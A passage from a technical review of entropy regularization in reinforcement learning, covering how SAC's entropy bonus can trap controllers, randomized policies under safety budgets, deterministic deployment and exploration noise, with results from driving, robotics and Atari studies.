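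Raising the penalty for a miss from 20 to 2,000 would not noticeably change the integrals, since the softmax policy hardly ever misses. The reward in the doomed state matters much more. At temperature 1, the agent favours the doomed state for any reward there between −1.30 and +1, so lowering that reward from −1 to −2 would remove the trap. Lowering the temperature below 0.87 would also remove it. At a low temperature $\alpha$, the agent favours the doomed state only if the reward there is more than about $1-2.3\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.77, which is nearly as high as the reward for success.

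### Why more training does not help

The general theorem applies to any state in any decision problem with continuous actions. A designer can insert extra states just after that state to make the best entropy-regularized policy there follow any distribution over actions, including a terrible one. The policy's behaviour in all the other original states stays the same. With suitable rewards, the policy that maximizes reward alone doesn't change either.

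Each inserted state is a fork (a "bifurcation"). Actions in an interval of width $w_c$ continue to the original next state, and actions in a separate interval of width $w_e$ end the run with a fixed reward. If continuing is worth $Q_c$ and ending is worth $Q_e$, the soft value of the fork is

$$V=\alpha\ln\big(w_c\,e^{Q_c/\alpha}+w_e\,e^{Q_e/\alpha}\big).$$

The designer can give the fork any soft value by adjusting the widths and the final reward. These values determine what the softmax policy does one step earlier. A learner without the bonus would value the fork at the larger of $Q_c$ and $Q_e$, whatever the widths. If the designer repeats the construction at every state, the best entropy-regularized policy in the resulting problem earns as little as the worst policy in the original problem, even though some policy still earns the original maximum.

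More training helps a learner that has seen too little data or settled on a policy too early, but it doesn't help here because the wrong policy maximizes the objective. The theorem describes that maximum directly, without a neural network or sampling, so extra training only moves a learner closer to the bad action, and a learner that converges perfectly ends up with it.

The theorem proves that such traps can exist, but not how common they are. It also requires continuous actions. With $n$ discrete actions, the total bonus is always between zero and $\alpha\ln n/(1-\gamma)$, so the best entropy-regularized policy can lose at most that much reward. For four actions, a temperature of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 28. Continuous entropy has no lower bound, so the bonus can penalize a precise policy by any amount.

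### Where SAC loses to PPO and where it wins

To see whether traps arise in practice, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. PPO did better on three tasks with realistic dynamics: a vehicle following a curved path at high speed with tyres that can slip, a quadrotor tracking a straight path after a small disturbance, and a small four-legged robot with eight joints. SAC always failed the quadrotor task, which requires controlling all four rotor speeds separately, but it learned an easier version in which it set only the total thrust and the pitch.

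The order reversed on the other three tasks, where SAC did better than PPO. Obstacle2D has a wall between the agent and its goal, and a direct approach earns reward until the agent reaches the wall. PPO got stuck there, and its action distribution narrowed until it stopped trying anything else. SAC kept a wider distribution and found the ends of the wall. On Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing up and balance, both algorithms reached the top, but PPO kept falling back. On the Hopper, the bonus again favoured an action with a lower estimated reward. SAC leaned forward when standing steadily looked better at that stage of training, but the robot could recover from leaning, and the movement later earned more reward.

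Comparing SAC with PPO cannot isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because the two algorithms also differ in how they use past experience. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an extra critic on the data SAC had collected, leaving out future entropy, and compared the two critics at critical states. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's critic gave higher values to carrying on and steering further off. The critic without entropy gave high values only to a small region of actions that steered the vehicle back while braking, and PPO had learned an action of this kind. SAC's data therefore contained enough information to find the right action, but the entropy term led SAC's critic to give higher values to the wrong ones.

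### Correcting the bonus state by state

A further experiment tests a modified version of SAC. At each state, the algorithm samples several actions and lists their values under both the soft and the plain critic. It trains the actor on the usual soft values if the two lists are similar enough, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them, and on the plain values otherwise. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations; higher scores are better.

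| Task | SAC, fixed temperature | SAC, automatic temperature | SAC with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The quadrotor result is the clearest, because the spreads for the vehicle overlap heavily. Automatic temperature tuning helped the vehicle and hurt the quadrotor. This tuning changes one temperature for all states, whereas the trap involves a few of them. The correction also improved soft Q-learning, another entropy-regularized algorithm, on both tasks.

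The correction removes the future bonus from the critic's values in the states it singles out, whereas SACLite removes it in every state. In the toy problem, this would make the good state worth +1 and the doomed state −1, and the softmax policy would choose the good state 88% of the time. The failure therefore comes from the same future bonus that supports the viability argument.

Zhang and colleagues do not offer the correction as a practical algorithm. Comparing the critics properly requires the values both assign to the whole range of actions at each state. A few sampled actions can cover that range for two controls, but not for the dozens of joints on a humanoid robot. The correction can also remove some of the bonus's benefits. On the Hopper, average performance fell slightly and the spread between runs tripled.

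### A budget for the whole run

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, limit the total randomness of a run instead. SAC's automatic tuning compares the entropy of single steps with a target and ignores how much randomness will follow. The new method trains one critic for future reward and another for future entropy, and adjusts the temperature until

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big]=\frac{\rho\,\bar H}{1-\gamma}.$$

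Here $\bar H$ is SAC's usual target entropy, the negative of the number of action dimensions, and $\rho$ sets the size of the budget. Because $\bar H$ is negative, a larger $\rho$ means less randomness. Keeping the critics separate also stops temperature changes from shifting their training targets.

On eight simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat seven other algorithms. On the Humanoid, a two-legged robot with 17 action dimensions, it scored 12,542, against 10,829 for the algorithm it builds on. Removing the parts one at a time showed that the limit on the whole run contributed 756 points of the 1,713-point gain, the separate critics 331, and a lower entropy target 626.

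The Humanoid and one other walking robot used $\rho=20$ because they fall easily when their actions are too random. If the robot spread this entropy budget evenly, each action dimension would have an entropy of −20 nats per step. A uniform distribution with that entropy is about two billionths wide, so the best setting for these robots requires very little randomness. Scores dropped when $\rho$ rose to 30.

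The theoretical case for the method is weaker than its results. Zhan and colleagues prove that a smaller entropy budget raises an upper bound on the return, but this doesn't imply a higher return. The budget also doesn't control which states the policy acts randomly in. At any given temperature, the actor's objective still rewards future entropy just as SAC's does, so the actor can still use the budget in doomed states. The method escapes a trap like the one in the toy problem only if the budget lowers the temperature enough.

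Some failures may come from estimating the entropy bonus and the task reward together, rather than from rewarding future entropy itself. Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy SoftMax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, added a future entropy reward to PPO and estimated it separately from the task reward. This improved performance and generalization in various environments.

### Wide policies and bad estimates

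The trap in the toy problem exists even with an exact critic, but a high temperature can also make the critic inaccurate. SAC's critic learns partly from its own value estimates for the policy's next actions. The wide policy that a high temperature encourages often draws actions that rarely appear in the stored experience, so the critic's estimates for them are unreliable.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this on a problem with one state and actions between −5 and 5. The reward has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2. They gave SAC stored data only for actions between −3 and 0 and let it collect no more. At temperature 0.1, the critic overestimated the actions it had no data for, but the policy was narrow enough to avoid them and settled on the peak at −2. At temperature 0.15, the policy spread across the whole range early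 in training. The critic then computed new estimates from its own inaccurate ones, and its values grew without limit. The policy followed these values toward higher actions and ended up at neither peak.

This case is extreme because the learner cannot collect new data. A learner that could would try the overrated actions and correct its estimates, but on a real road, trying them may cause a crash.

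Hussing and colleagues still use high temperatures, but to make separate training runs produce policies that behave alike, which would make safety tests on one run more informative about the next. Their method trains two critics and raises the temperature in states where the critics' estimates differ. If the temperature is at least the largest difference between the estimates divided by a constant $\kappa$, the critics' softmax policies differ by at most $2\kappa$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Over 18 simulated control tasks, the method cut the differences between runs about a hundredfold, and with a well-chosen setting it did so without losing return. The method needs critics built to handle unfamiliar actions. At the strictest setting, a version of SAC with such a critic lost about 5% of its return, while a less protected version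 lost more than 10%.

### What happens in driving

Uddin, Raza and colleagues (CVPR 2026) use the opposite rule in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lowering the weight on entropy when the controller's uncertainty is high. The uncertainty measure combines noise in the observations, such as fog, with disagreement among several critics. In the driving simulator CARLA, the full system had six collisions per 1,000 km, compared with eight without this adjustment. That difference could easily be chance unless the tests covered many thousands of kilometres. Reducing randomness also doesn't necessarily make the controller more cautious, since its most likely action may be wrong. A separate reward term for staying in well-observed situations addresses that problem more directly.

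The two rules contradict each other less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. Hussing and colleagues want policies from different runs to agree, which a flat distribution achieves. Uddin and colleagues want the car to avoid erratic actions when visibility is poor.

In *SoftCTRL*, Huynh and Nguyen (2024) trained controllers on about 100 hours of recorded city driving and tested them on 100 new 25-second scenes. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car. Plain SAC had 48 failures (collisions or departures of more than 4 metres from the recorded route), while a controller that imitated human drivers had 34. SAC also exceeded a comfortable acceleration in 13.6% of frames, compared with 3.9% for imitation. Huynh and Nguyen attribute SAC's swerving and abrupt braking to the entropy bonus, which pushes the policy towards a uniform distribution.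 The temperature, which driving studies often call the entropy coefficient, sets the weight of this bonus.

Their own method keeps the bonus and adds a penalty for straying from the imitation policy. It had 28 failures and drove as smoothly as the imitation policy. With the penalty held fixed, training failed to converge at an entropy coefficient of zero. A coefficient of 0.7 gave a good balance, and values of 4 and 7 gave similar or fewer failures with smoother driving. The swerving therefore seems to come more from using a bonus without anything to keep the policy near sensible driving than from the size of the bonus.

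*Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (Shamass, 2026) suggests that removing the bonus can reduce one kind of accident but increase another. In the simulator MetaDrive, Shamass took a controller trained in light traffic and trained it further in heavier traffic. With the bonus, 39% of test episodes had a collision and 10% ended off the road. Without it, collisions fell to 31%, but road departures rose to 24% and the average return dropped from 162 to 138. The comparison used only one training run for each setting.

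The largest effects come from a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain* (Polovina, 2025). Polovina trained SAC in a simple highway simulator with five entropy settings and five runs per setting. The table shows the range of crash rates over four traffic densities, on the training road and on a harder one.

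| Entropy coefficient | Same road as in training | Fewer lanes, aggressive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 12–22% | 64–71% |
| 0.05 | 2–4% | 4–16% |
| 0.2 | 0–2% | 10–16% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0–4% |
| Automatic | 0–2% | 0–3% |

The controller with almost no bonus crashed far more often, but it had also learned least during training, so poor exploration could explain its crashes just as well as a missing safety margin could. The controller with a setting of 0.9 is more informative because it earned less reward in training than the one with 0.2 but crashed less on the harder road. An earlier Delft bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Ortal, 2023), found a similar trade-off in CARLA, where higher entropy helped in unfamiliar environments but lowered performance in the training environment.

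### Which features of a task decide

In both the toy problem and the example of the car that chooses a broad road over a ledge, the policy gives up reward whenever the entropy it gains, multiplied by the temperature, is worth more. The car loses a little reward but still reaches its destination, while the toy agent fails at its task in exchange for a free choice among useless actions. The bonus protects when the option that leaves more actions open also leads to the goal. Ordinary highway driving usually has such an option, since a car can slow down or leave a larger gap, but a quadrotor that is losing height does not.

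The penalty for failure has to be large relative to the temperature. In the toy problem, the penalty is 20 for a miss and only 1 for doom. If both were 20, the softmax policy would enter the doomed state about once in a hundred million runs, in line with the guarantee by Massiani and colleagues for large penalties. The rewards in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks measured only distance from the target, deviation from the path or tilt, with no separate penalty for losing control.

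The length of a failure also matters, because a controller that can no longer avoid a crash still receives the entropy bonus until the run ends. Suppose a skid lasts 20 steps and allows 2.3 nats more entropy per step than a precise recovery. At temperature 0.2, the skid yields about 9 in extra bonus, so the crash penalty must exceed that for the recovery to score higher.

The need for exact actions does little harm when mistakes are easy to correct. Shamass also tested SAC on a cart that has to stop at a target in the shortest time, for which only full thrust in one direction or the other is optimal. SAC took 31.6 steps on average, compared with about 30.3 for the best possible controller. If the cart pushes slightly too weakly, it loses a little time but can push harder at the next step.

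The effect of ending a run at failure depends on the sign of the entropy. In the pendulum and Hopper experiments by Massiani and colleagues, ending the run added to the penalty for failing. But continuous entropy is negative for a narrow policy, which turns the bonus into a penalty. For a robot with six motors, at SAC's default entropy target of −6 and a temperature of 0.2, the entropy term subtracts 1.2 at each step. Falling over would end those deductions, so each step upright has to bring more than 1.2 in reward, or the fall has to carry its own penalty.

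## Safety budgets that call for randomness, and switching it off after training

An entropy bonus makes a controller random by rewarding randomness. A limit on average cost can make a controller random even without a bonus, because the policy with the highest reward within the limit may have to choose some actions at random. Engineers often switch off the randomness before deployment, which may push the controller over its limit.

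### Why a budget changes the best policy

Without a budget, a controller that observes the full state never needs to randomize. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Choosing each action with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives an expected total reward of at most $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$, a weighted average that cannot exceed the largest $Q$ value. Always choosing the action with the largest $Q$ therefore never loses reward in any state. Randomizing among actions tied for the largest $Q$ does equally well.

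This argument needs a single quantity to maximize. A constrained Markov decision process has a second quantity to keep under a limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Suppose a delivery car makes one choice per trip. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 with a safety cost of 1, driving slowly earns 4 with a cost of 0, and the expected cost per trip may not exceed a budget of 0.2. If the car drives fast with probability $p$, its expected reward is $4+6p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The best policy within the budget is therefore $p=0.2$, which earns 5.2 on average. Of the two deterministic policies, always driving fast exceeds the budget by a factor of five, and always driving slowly earns 4. Randomizing therefore earns 1.2 more per trip on average than the only deterministic policy within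 the budget.

Four trips in five have a cost of 0, and the fast trips have a cost of 1. The average of 0.2 meets the budget, even though every fast trip exceeds it. This is acceptable if the cost represents tyre wear, which adds up over many trips. But if a cost of 1 represents an injury, the budget permits an injury on one trip in five.

Engineers often solve such problems by applying a penalty $\lambda$ to each unit of cost and maximizing $r-\lambda c$. Fast driving is worth $10-\lambda$ and slow driving 4. The car always drives fast when $\lambda$ is below 6 and always drives slowly when it is above 6. At $\lambda=6$ the two are worth the same, and only the budget determines how often to choose each. A training program that adjusts $\lambda$ for a deterministic controller will tend to switch between always driving fast and always driving slowly without ever finding the 20% mix.

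Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning: Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*, notes that with $L$ limits the optimal policy randomizes in at most $L$ states. A car with one safety budget and a million states would therefore randomize in at most one of them. Its action entropy would be zero in every other state, even though the random choice in that one state may decide whether the trip uses a large share of the budget.

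A controller that keeps count of its spending may not need the toss at all. Divide the trip into 100 equal stretches, each with a hundredth of the reward and cost. The car can earn an average of 5.2 in three ways:

- It tosses once at the start. One trip in five costs 1.
- It tosses separately for every stretch. About 44% of trips go over budget, but fewer than 1% cost more than 0.3.
- It drives fast on exactly 20 stretches. Every trip costs exactly 0.2.

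The third policy is deterministic once the state includes the money already spent. Randomness increases reward here only when the cost cannot be divided into small enough amounts, or when the controller does not track its spending.

### When every action has to be allowed

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, also add the remaining budget to the state, but for a harder problem. Their controller learns from a simulator that may not match the real world. To account for the mismatch, they assume an adversary sets the probabilities of what happens after each action, within a given distance of the simulator's. The adversary can change these probabilities at every step, based on everything that has happened so far. The controller has to collect a minimum total of some useful quantity, which works like a limit on cost. Ganguly and Ghosh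 show that a policy based only on the current state can fall short of the best possible reward, since the right last action may depend on how much the controller has already collected.

They then consider a strict version of the requirement, in which the policy must still guarantee the minimum after every history that can occur, whatever the adversary does. They prove that this is equivalent to meeting the minimum on every possible run, and also to giving probability only to allowed actions, meaning those after which the guarantee can still be kept.

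Under this rule, mixing actions has no benefit. Suppose a policy mixes a forbidden action with a safe one so that their average meets the requirement. If the policy picks the forbidden action, the adversary can send the controller to a next state where the guarantee no longer holds. So every action in the mix must itself be allowed. Among allowed actions only reward matters, and an average of rewards cannot exceed the largest one, so some deterministic policy is optimal. In the fast-or-slow example, a limit of 0.2 on every trip allows only slow driving, and the car earns 4.

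A policy that chooses randomly among allowed actions still meets the strict rule. An entropy bonus that spreads probability over viable actions is therefore compatible with the rule, although spreading it does not increase task reward.

The strict rule requires a list of every state that each action might lead to, and a list estimated from samples can miss a rare outcome. The rule may also have no solution, because some ways of modelling the mismatch let the adversary move the controller to any state, including hopeless ones. Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm therefore limits only the worst-case average, and under this looser limit a mix of two actions can again be best. In one of their examples, the controller earns 0 under the strict rule and 1/2 under the looser one. If the designer knows every reachable state, a small change to the algorithm restores the guarantee for every run.

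### Randomized plans under a limit on failure

The probability of failure is the average of a quantity that equals 1 when a run fails and 0 when it does not, so a limit on that probability is also a limit on an average. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) shows that randomness can therefore help here too. In its introductory example, a driver must keep the chance of failure to at most 1%. Route A costs 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, while route B costs 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. B alone is too risky, but choosing between the routes with a fair coin costs 15 on average and fails exactly 1% of the time.

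The toss happens once, before the start, and the controller then keeps to the chosen plan. Ono and colleagues prove that a problem with $K$ limits never needs a mix of more than $K+1$ plans. They also prove that the mix saves exactly the *duality gap*, which is the difference between the cost of the best single plan within the limit and a bound on the achievable cost. The bound is found by adding a penalty for each unit of risk, finding the best single plan under that penalty, and choosing the penalty that makes the bound tightest. In the fast-or-slow example, the bound is a reward of 5.2 and the best deterministic policy earns 4, so the gap is 1.2. With one limit, a simple search for the right penalty also produces the two plans to mix.

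The table shows three of their cases. The second is a robot finding its way among obstacles, with path length as the cost.

| Case | Failure limit | Best single plan: failure rate, cost | Best mix: failure rate, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 1% | 0.5%, 20 | 1%, 15 |
| Path among obstacles | 2% | 0.64%, 130.8 | 2%, 104.2 |
| Mars landing | 0.1% | 0.016%, 645.5 | 0.1%, 644.8 |

The Mars case uses real terrain from the East Margaritifer site. The lander can correct its course at three stages, with some error each time, and must avoid dangerous ground. The goal is to minimize the expected distance a rover would then drive to reach two science targets. The best strategy is to choose randomly between two plans, picking a cautious one with probability 84.9% and a riskier one, which fails 0.574% of the time, with probability 15.1%.

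In each case the mix shortens the distance by using risk that the best single plan had left unused. On Mars it saves about 0.1% of the driving distance and makes failure six times as likely. A mission planner who treats the 0.1% risk limit as a ceiling rather than an allowance would refuse that trade. The trade is better for the robot, whose path gets 20% shorter, but its chance of hitting an obstacle triples. Large savings also seem uncommon. When Ono and colleagues placed four obstacles at random in 200 test problems, the mix beat the best single plan in 37, often only slightly.

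Ono and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a landing site at random may sound unrealistic. They suggest imagining 1,000 landers, of which 999 must survive, with 849 sent to the first site and 151 to the other. This makes sense for a fleet, although a fixed list would work as well as a lottery. With one lander, what the limit means depends on who knows the result of the toss. Before the toss, the chance of failure is 0.1%. Once the engineers see that the risky plan has come up, the chance is 0.574%, and carrying it out would break their own rule. A limit that must still hold after the toss rules out the mix, for much the same reason that Ganguly and Ghosh's strict rule does.

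How a safety limit is stated can affect performance more than whether the policy is random. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, simulated a battery on a small power grid, where the cost measures how badly transmission lines overload. They wanted the total cost to exceed 0.3 in no more than 15% of runs. One way to ensure this is to keep the average cost below $0.15\times0.3=0.045$, because a total that averages 0.045 cannot exceed 0.3 more than 15% of the time. Under that average limit, the best single policy returned 4.452 and the best random mix of policies returned 4.455. A deterministic policy held directly to the 15% limit returned 4.464. The average limit was stricter than necessary, and mixing recovered only part of the lost return. Compared with the best single policy under the average limit, applying the 15% limit directly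 gained nearly four times as much as mixing did, though all of these differences are below 0.3%.

### Replacing the trained policy by its mode or mean

When a controller is trained by sampling actions from a probability distribution, training measures and improves the results of those sampled actions. A controller that always takes the most probable action, called the mode policy, is a different controller that may never have been run during training. With continuous actions, engineers usually take the mean of the distribution instead, which for a bell curve is also the mode.

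Switching off the randomness can keep a policy within its safety budget or push it over. In the fast-or-slow example, the mode always drives slowly, so the car stays within its budget but loses 1.2 in reward. If the budget is raised to 0.6, the best policy drives fast 60% of the time and meets the limit exactly, but its mode always drives fast, which uses 1 and exceeds the budget. By contrast, when failure carries a large penalty, the mode can be safe even though sampling is not.

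Always choosing the mode, the most probable action, can also fail because the system may never do something the task requires. Suppose a car's policy at a junction is to pull out with probability 0.1 each second and otherwise wait. If the car samples from this policy, it waits ten seconds on average. If it always chooses the mode, it waits forever if nothing in the scene changes. Choosing the mean action can fail too, for example by averaging a left turn and a right turn into driving straight ahead.

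Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, worked out when the switch is harmless. They observe that real applications often demand a deterministic policy for reliability, safety and traceability. Their stochastic policy is a deterministic one plus random noise. The noise has a mean of zero and a typical size of $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. If $J$ is the expected total reward, or the expected total of any one cost, then

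$$|J_{\text{deterministic}}-J_{\text{noisy}}|\le L\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

$L$ measures how strongly the total can respond to a change in the actions. For a robot with six motors, noise of 0.1 and $L=2$, the bound is $2\times0.1\times\sqrt6\approx0.49$. If the robot's cost averages 0.2 with noise, it averages at most 0.69 without it. To keep the final cost under 1, a designer could therefore train the noisy policy to stay under 0.51, leaving a margin of 0.49 that shrinks in proportion to the noise.

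The bound requires that a small change in the actions never causes a sudden jump in the expected total. This condition fails if a car clears a post by a millimetre in a simulator with no randomness of its own, because a tiny change in steering turns a safe run into a crash. $L$ also grows with the length of the run when noise enters at every step. The alternative is to add noise to the controller's parameters once per run, so that each run is deterministic. Then $d$ is the number of parameters, and a network with 10,000 parameters multiplies the bound by 100.

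Montenegro and colleagues go further and prove that training with noise under their algorithm, then switching the noise off, leads to the best deterministic policy within the limits. The proof requires stronger assumptions. Roughly, any policy that training can no longer improve must already be close to the best, which is hard to verify for a large neural network. The deterministic problem must also have a *saddle point*, a policy and a set of penalty weights for the limits such that neither can be improved while the other stays fixed.

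The fast-or-slow example has no saddle point among its deterministic policies. At any Lagrange multiplier up to 6, fast driving is a best response but exceeds the budget. At any multiplier from 6 upwards, slow driving is a best response but leaves part of the budget unused, so a lower multiplier would fit it better. A saddle point implies a zero duality gap, and Ono and colleagues proved that mixing policies then gains nothing. The guarantee for switching off randomness therefore covers only problems in which the budget did not require randomness. When randomness is required, a designer has to keep the random choice, accept a lower reward or let the controller track how much of the budget it has used.

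### Eight Atari games and eleven ways of choosing an action

Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, used Atari games to measure the effect of switching off randomness after training. They trained 40 agents with PPO, five for each of eight games, and had each agent play 100 episodes under each of eleven rules for choosing actions. One rule always took the most likely action. Five rules divided the network's action scores by a number before turning them into probabilities. The larger the divisor, the more random the actions, and a divisor of 1 reproduces the trained policy. The study calls this number a temperature, but it acts only after training and is not the weight of an entropy bonus. The other five rules flattened the probabilities in a different way, removed the one or two least likely actions, or did both.

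| Game | Most likely action | Sampling as trained | Best rule and its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 1,056 | Divisor 0.5: 1,106 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 96.6 | Most likely action |
| Breakout | 154 | 205 | Divisor 0.5: 242 |
| Enduro | 775 | 678 | Divisor 0.1: 787 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 22.0 | Least likely action removed: 22.1 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 13,740 | Divisor 0.1: 31,318 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 20.8 | Most likely action |
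| Qbert | 3,894 | 2,405 | Most likely action |

Deterministic play was best in three games and low or moderate randomness in five. That count slightly favors randomness, because ten of the rules tested had some randomness and only one was deterministic. The margin in Enduro is small and could be luck. Sampling from the trained policy did better than using its mode only in Alien, Breakout and Freeway. In Enduro and Kung-Fu Master, the best rule was much closer to the mode than to the trained policy.

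Some of the differences are still too large to dismiss. A divisor of 0.5 raised the Breakout score by 57% over deterministic play, and sampling as trained cut the Qbert score by 38%. Random action choice also improved the worst episode in one game and worsened it in another, which matters more for safety than the averages. In Breakout, the lowest score was 6 for deterministic play and 22 with a divisor of 0.5. In Pong, deterministic play scored the maximum of 21 in every episode, while a divisor of 2 produced at least one score of −19.

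Jang and colleagues attribute the losses from randomness to faults in the critic. They found that outcomes after unlikely actions were usually worse than the critic had predicted, and they conclude that the critic had seen too few such actions to judge them. Their measurement does not establish this, because the critic predicts the average outcome over all the actions the policy might take, and a trained policy gives low probability mainly to bad actions. Even a perfect critic's prediction would therefore be too high when the policy takes one of those actions. The simpler explanation for the losses is that more randomness leads to more bad actions.

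These results show that a policy and its mode can perform very differently, and that it is hard to predict which will do better. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in physical control. An Atari agent chooses from 3 to 18 separate actions, whereas a robot arm's controller sends continuous commands, and a slightly different value is often nearly as good. A game score does not distinguish harm from slow progress, and losing a ball has no consequences outside the game. Physical machines also have noisy sensors and imperfect motors, which may break a deterministic controller out of a loop that it would repeat indefinitely in a game. Massiani and colleagues ran pendulum and Hopper experiments, which are closer to physical control, and found that the mode did well, but they did not compare it with sampling.

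### Hidden state and getting stuck

Randomness helped in five games, and Jang and colleagues suggest this may be because different situations look the same to the agent. The proof that a deterministic policy is good enough assumes that the controller sees the full state. If two states look alike but need different actions, a controller that reacts only to what it sees now has to use the same rule for both.

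Take a corridor of three squares with a charging point in the middle. A robot starts at either end with equal probability, and the two ends look identical to its camera. From the left end it has to move right, and from the right end it has to move left. If it always moves right, it reaches the charger in one step from the left end and pushes against the wall for ever from the right end. Suppose instead that it moves right with probability $q$. The expected number of steps is

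$$\frac12\Big(\frac1q+\frac1{1-q}\Big),$$

which is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$, where it equals 2. At $q=0.9$ it is 5.6, and at $q=1$ it is infinite. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the chance that the robot is still stuck is about one in a thousand.

A robot with memory does better than one that flips a coin. It can follow a deterministic rule of moving right first, then left if it is still at an end, which takes 1.5 steps on average and never more than two. Hidden state is therefore a reason to randomize mainly for controllers that can neither remember nor measure what they are missing. On a real vehicle, random moves to escape a deadlock also add a risk that is absent in an empty corridor, because there may be an undetected person behind the car.

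Jang and colleagues did not test their explanation. They point out that a single screen does not show how fast a ball is moving, but their agents received the last four frames, from which a network can work out much of the motion. Another plausible explanation is that agents playing deterministically got stuck in loops. Researchers testing the Deep Q-Network, an early Atari agent, made it act randomly about 5% of the time to prevent this, a practice that later work largely dropped. The Breakout scores fit the loop explanation because they form a low and a high cluster, and agents that sampled actions as they had in training landed in the low cluster less often than agents that played deterministically. Giving the agents a longer memory could test whether hidden information was the cause.

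### What sampling costs in testing

After an accident, engineers can feed the recorded inputs to a deterministic controller and get the same commands again. With a sampled policy, they also need the random numbers it drew, so the vehicle has to log them. Replaying the log shows what the controller did, but engineers need the policy's action probabilities to tell how likely it was to do that.

Rare actions also increase the number of test runs needed before release. A tester needs about $3/p$ runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs. For the car that drives fast on 20% of trips, 14 trips are enough, but an action that occurs once in a thousand runs requires about 3,000 runs. A team that simulated the Mars mix ten times would have a 19% chance of never seeing the risky plan.

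Tossing a coin once at the start, as Ono and colleagues do, makes testing much easier. The team can test the two plans separately and combine the results using the known odds. If a controller instead tosses a coin to choose between two actions at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{100}$ possible sequences, and the team can test only a sample of them.

Sampling can also make results more variable. To estimate an average score to within 5%, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about $(1.96\,v/0.05)^2$ episodes, where $v$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In Qbert, Jang and colleagues measured $v=0.18$ for deterministic play and 0.68 for sampling as trained, so a tester would need about 50 and 710 episodes respectively. In Breakout, deterministic play would need more episodes than sampling with a divisor of 0.5, about 1,420 against 530, because the deterministic agents alternated between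 very good and very poor games. A deterministic controller can still produce erratic results when its starting conditions vary.

Jang and colleagues recommend tuning the amount of randomness at run time, starting with deterministic or nearly deterministic action choice and checking both the score and its stability on new runs. If a controller has a safety budget, testers also have to measure how much of the budget it uses on those runs, and the controller has to choose actions by the same rule it will use on the road.

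## Exploration noise and methods for exploring safely

A controller learns what an action is worth by trying it. Suppose a delivery robot can leave a building by two corridors. On its first day, the left corridor takes 60 seconds. The right one normally takes 40, but a parked trolley slows the robot to 90. A robot that always repeats its best result so far will keep using the left corridor and never learn that the right one is normally faster. Exploration noise occasionally sends it down the right corridor again.

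The simplest noise is the same everywhere, on an open floor and at the top of a staircase. Suppose it produces a harmful action once in 10,000 steps, and the robot acts ten times a second. An hour has 36,000 steps, so if the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{36{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-3.6}\approx 97\%.$$

The chance of a harmful action at each step has to fall to about one in 3.6 million to bring the hourly chance down to 1%. Even then, the chance of at least one harmful action in 100 hours of training is 63%.

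With Gaussian noise, about one draw in 10,000 lies more than 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, so checking the typical size of the noise reveals little about the rare draws that cause harm. Cutting off the tails of the distribution helps if only extreme commands are harmful, but it doesn't protect a robot at the top of a staircase, which can fall after an ordinary step forward.

### Noise that shakes and noise that drifts

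White noise, which is independent at each step, can command a motor forwards at one moment and backwards a tenth of a second later. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the resulting shaking leads to poor exploration and can damage a real robot. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a research robot fitted with oversized motors so that random exploration would not wear them out. The robot still wore holes in its feet while learning.

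*Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) describes a family of noise whose power at frequency $f$ is proportional to $1/f^\beta$, where $\beta$ is 0 for white noise, 1 for pink noise and 2 for red noise. A higher $\beta$ makes the noise smoother by putting more of its power into slow changes, so it keeps pushing in one direction for longer.

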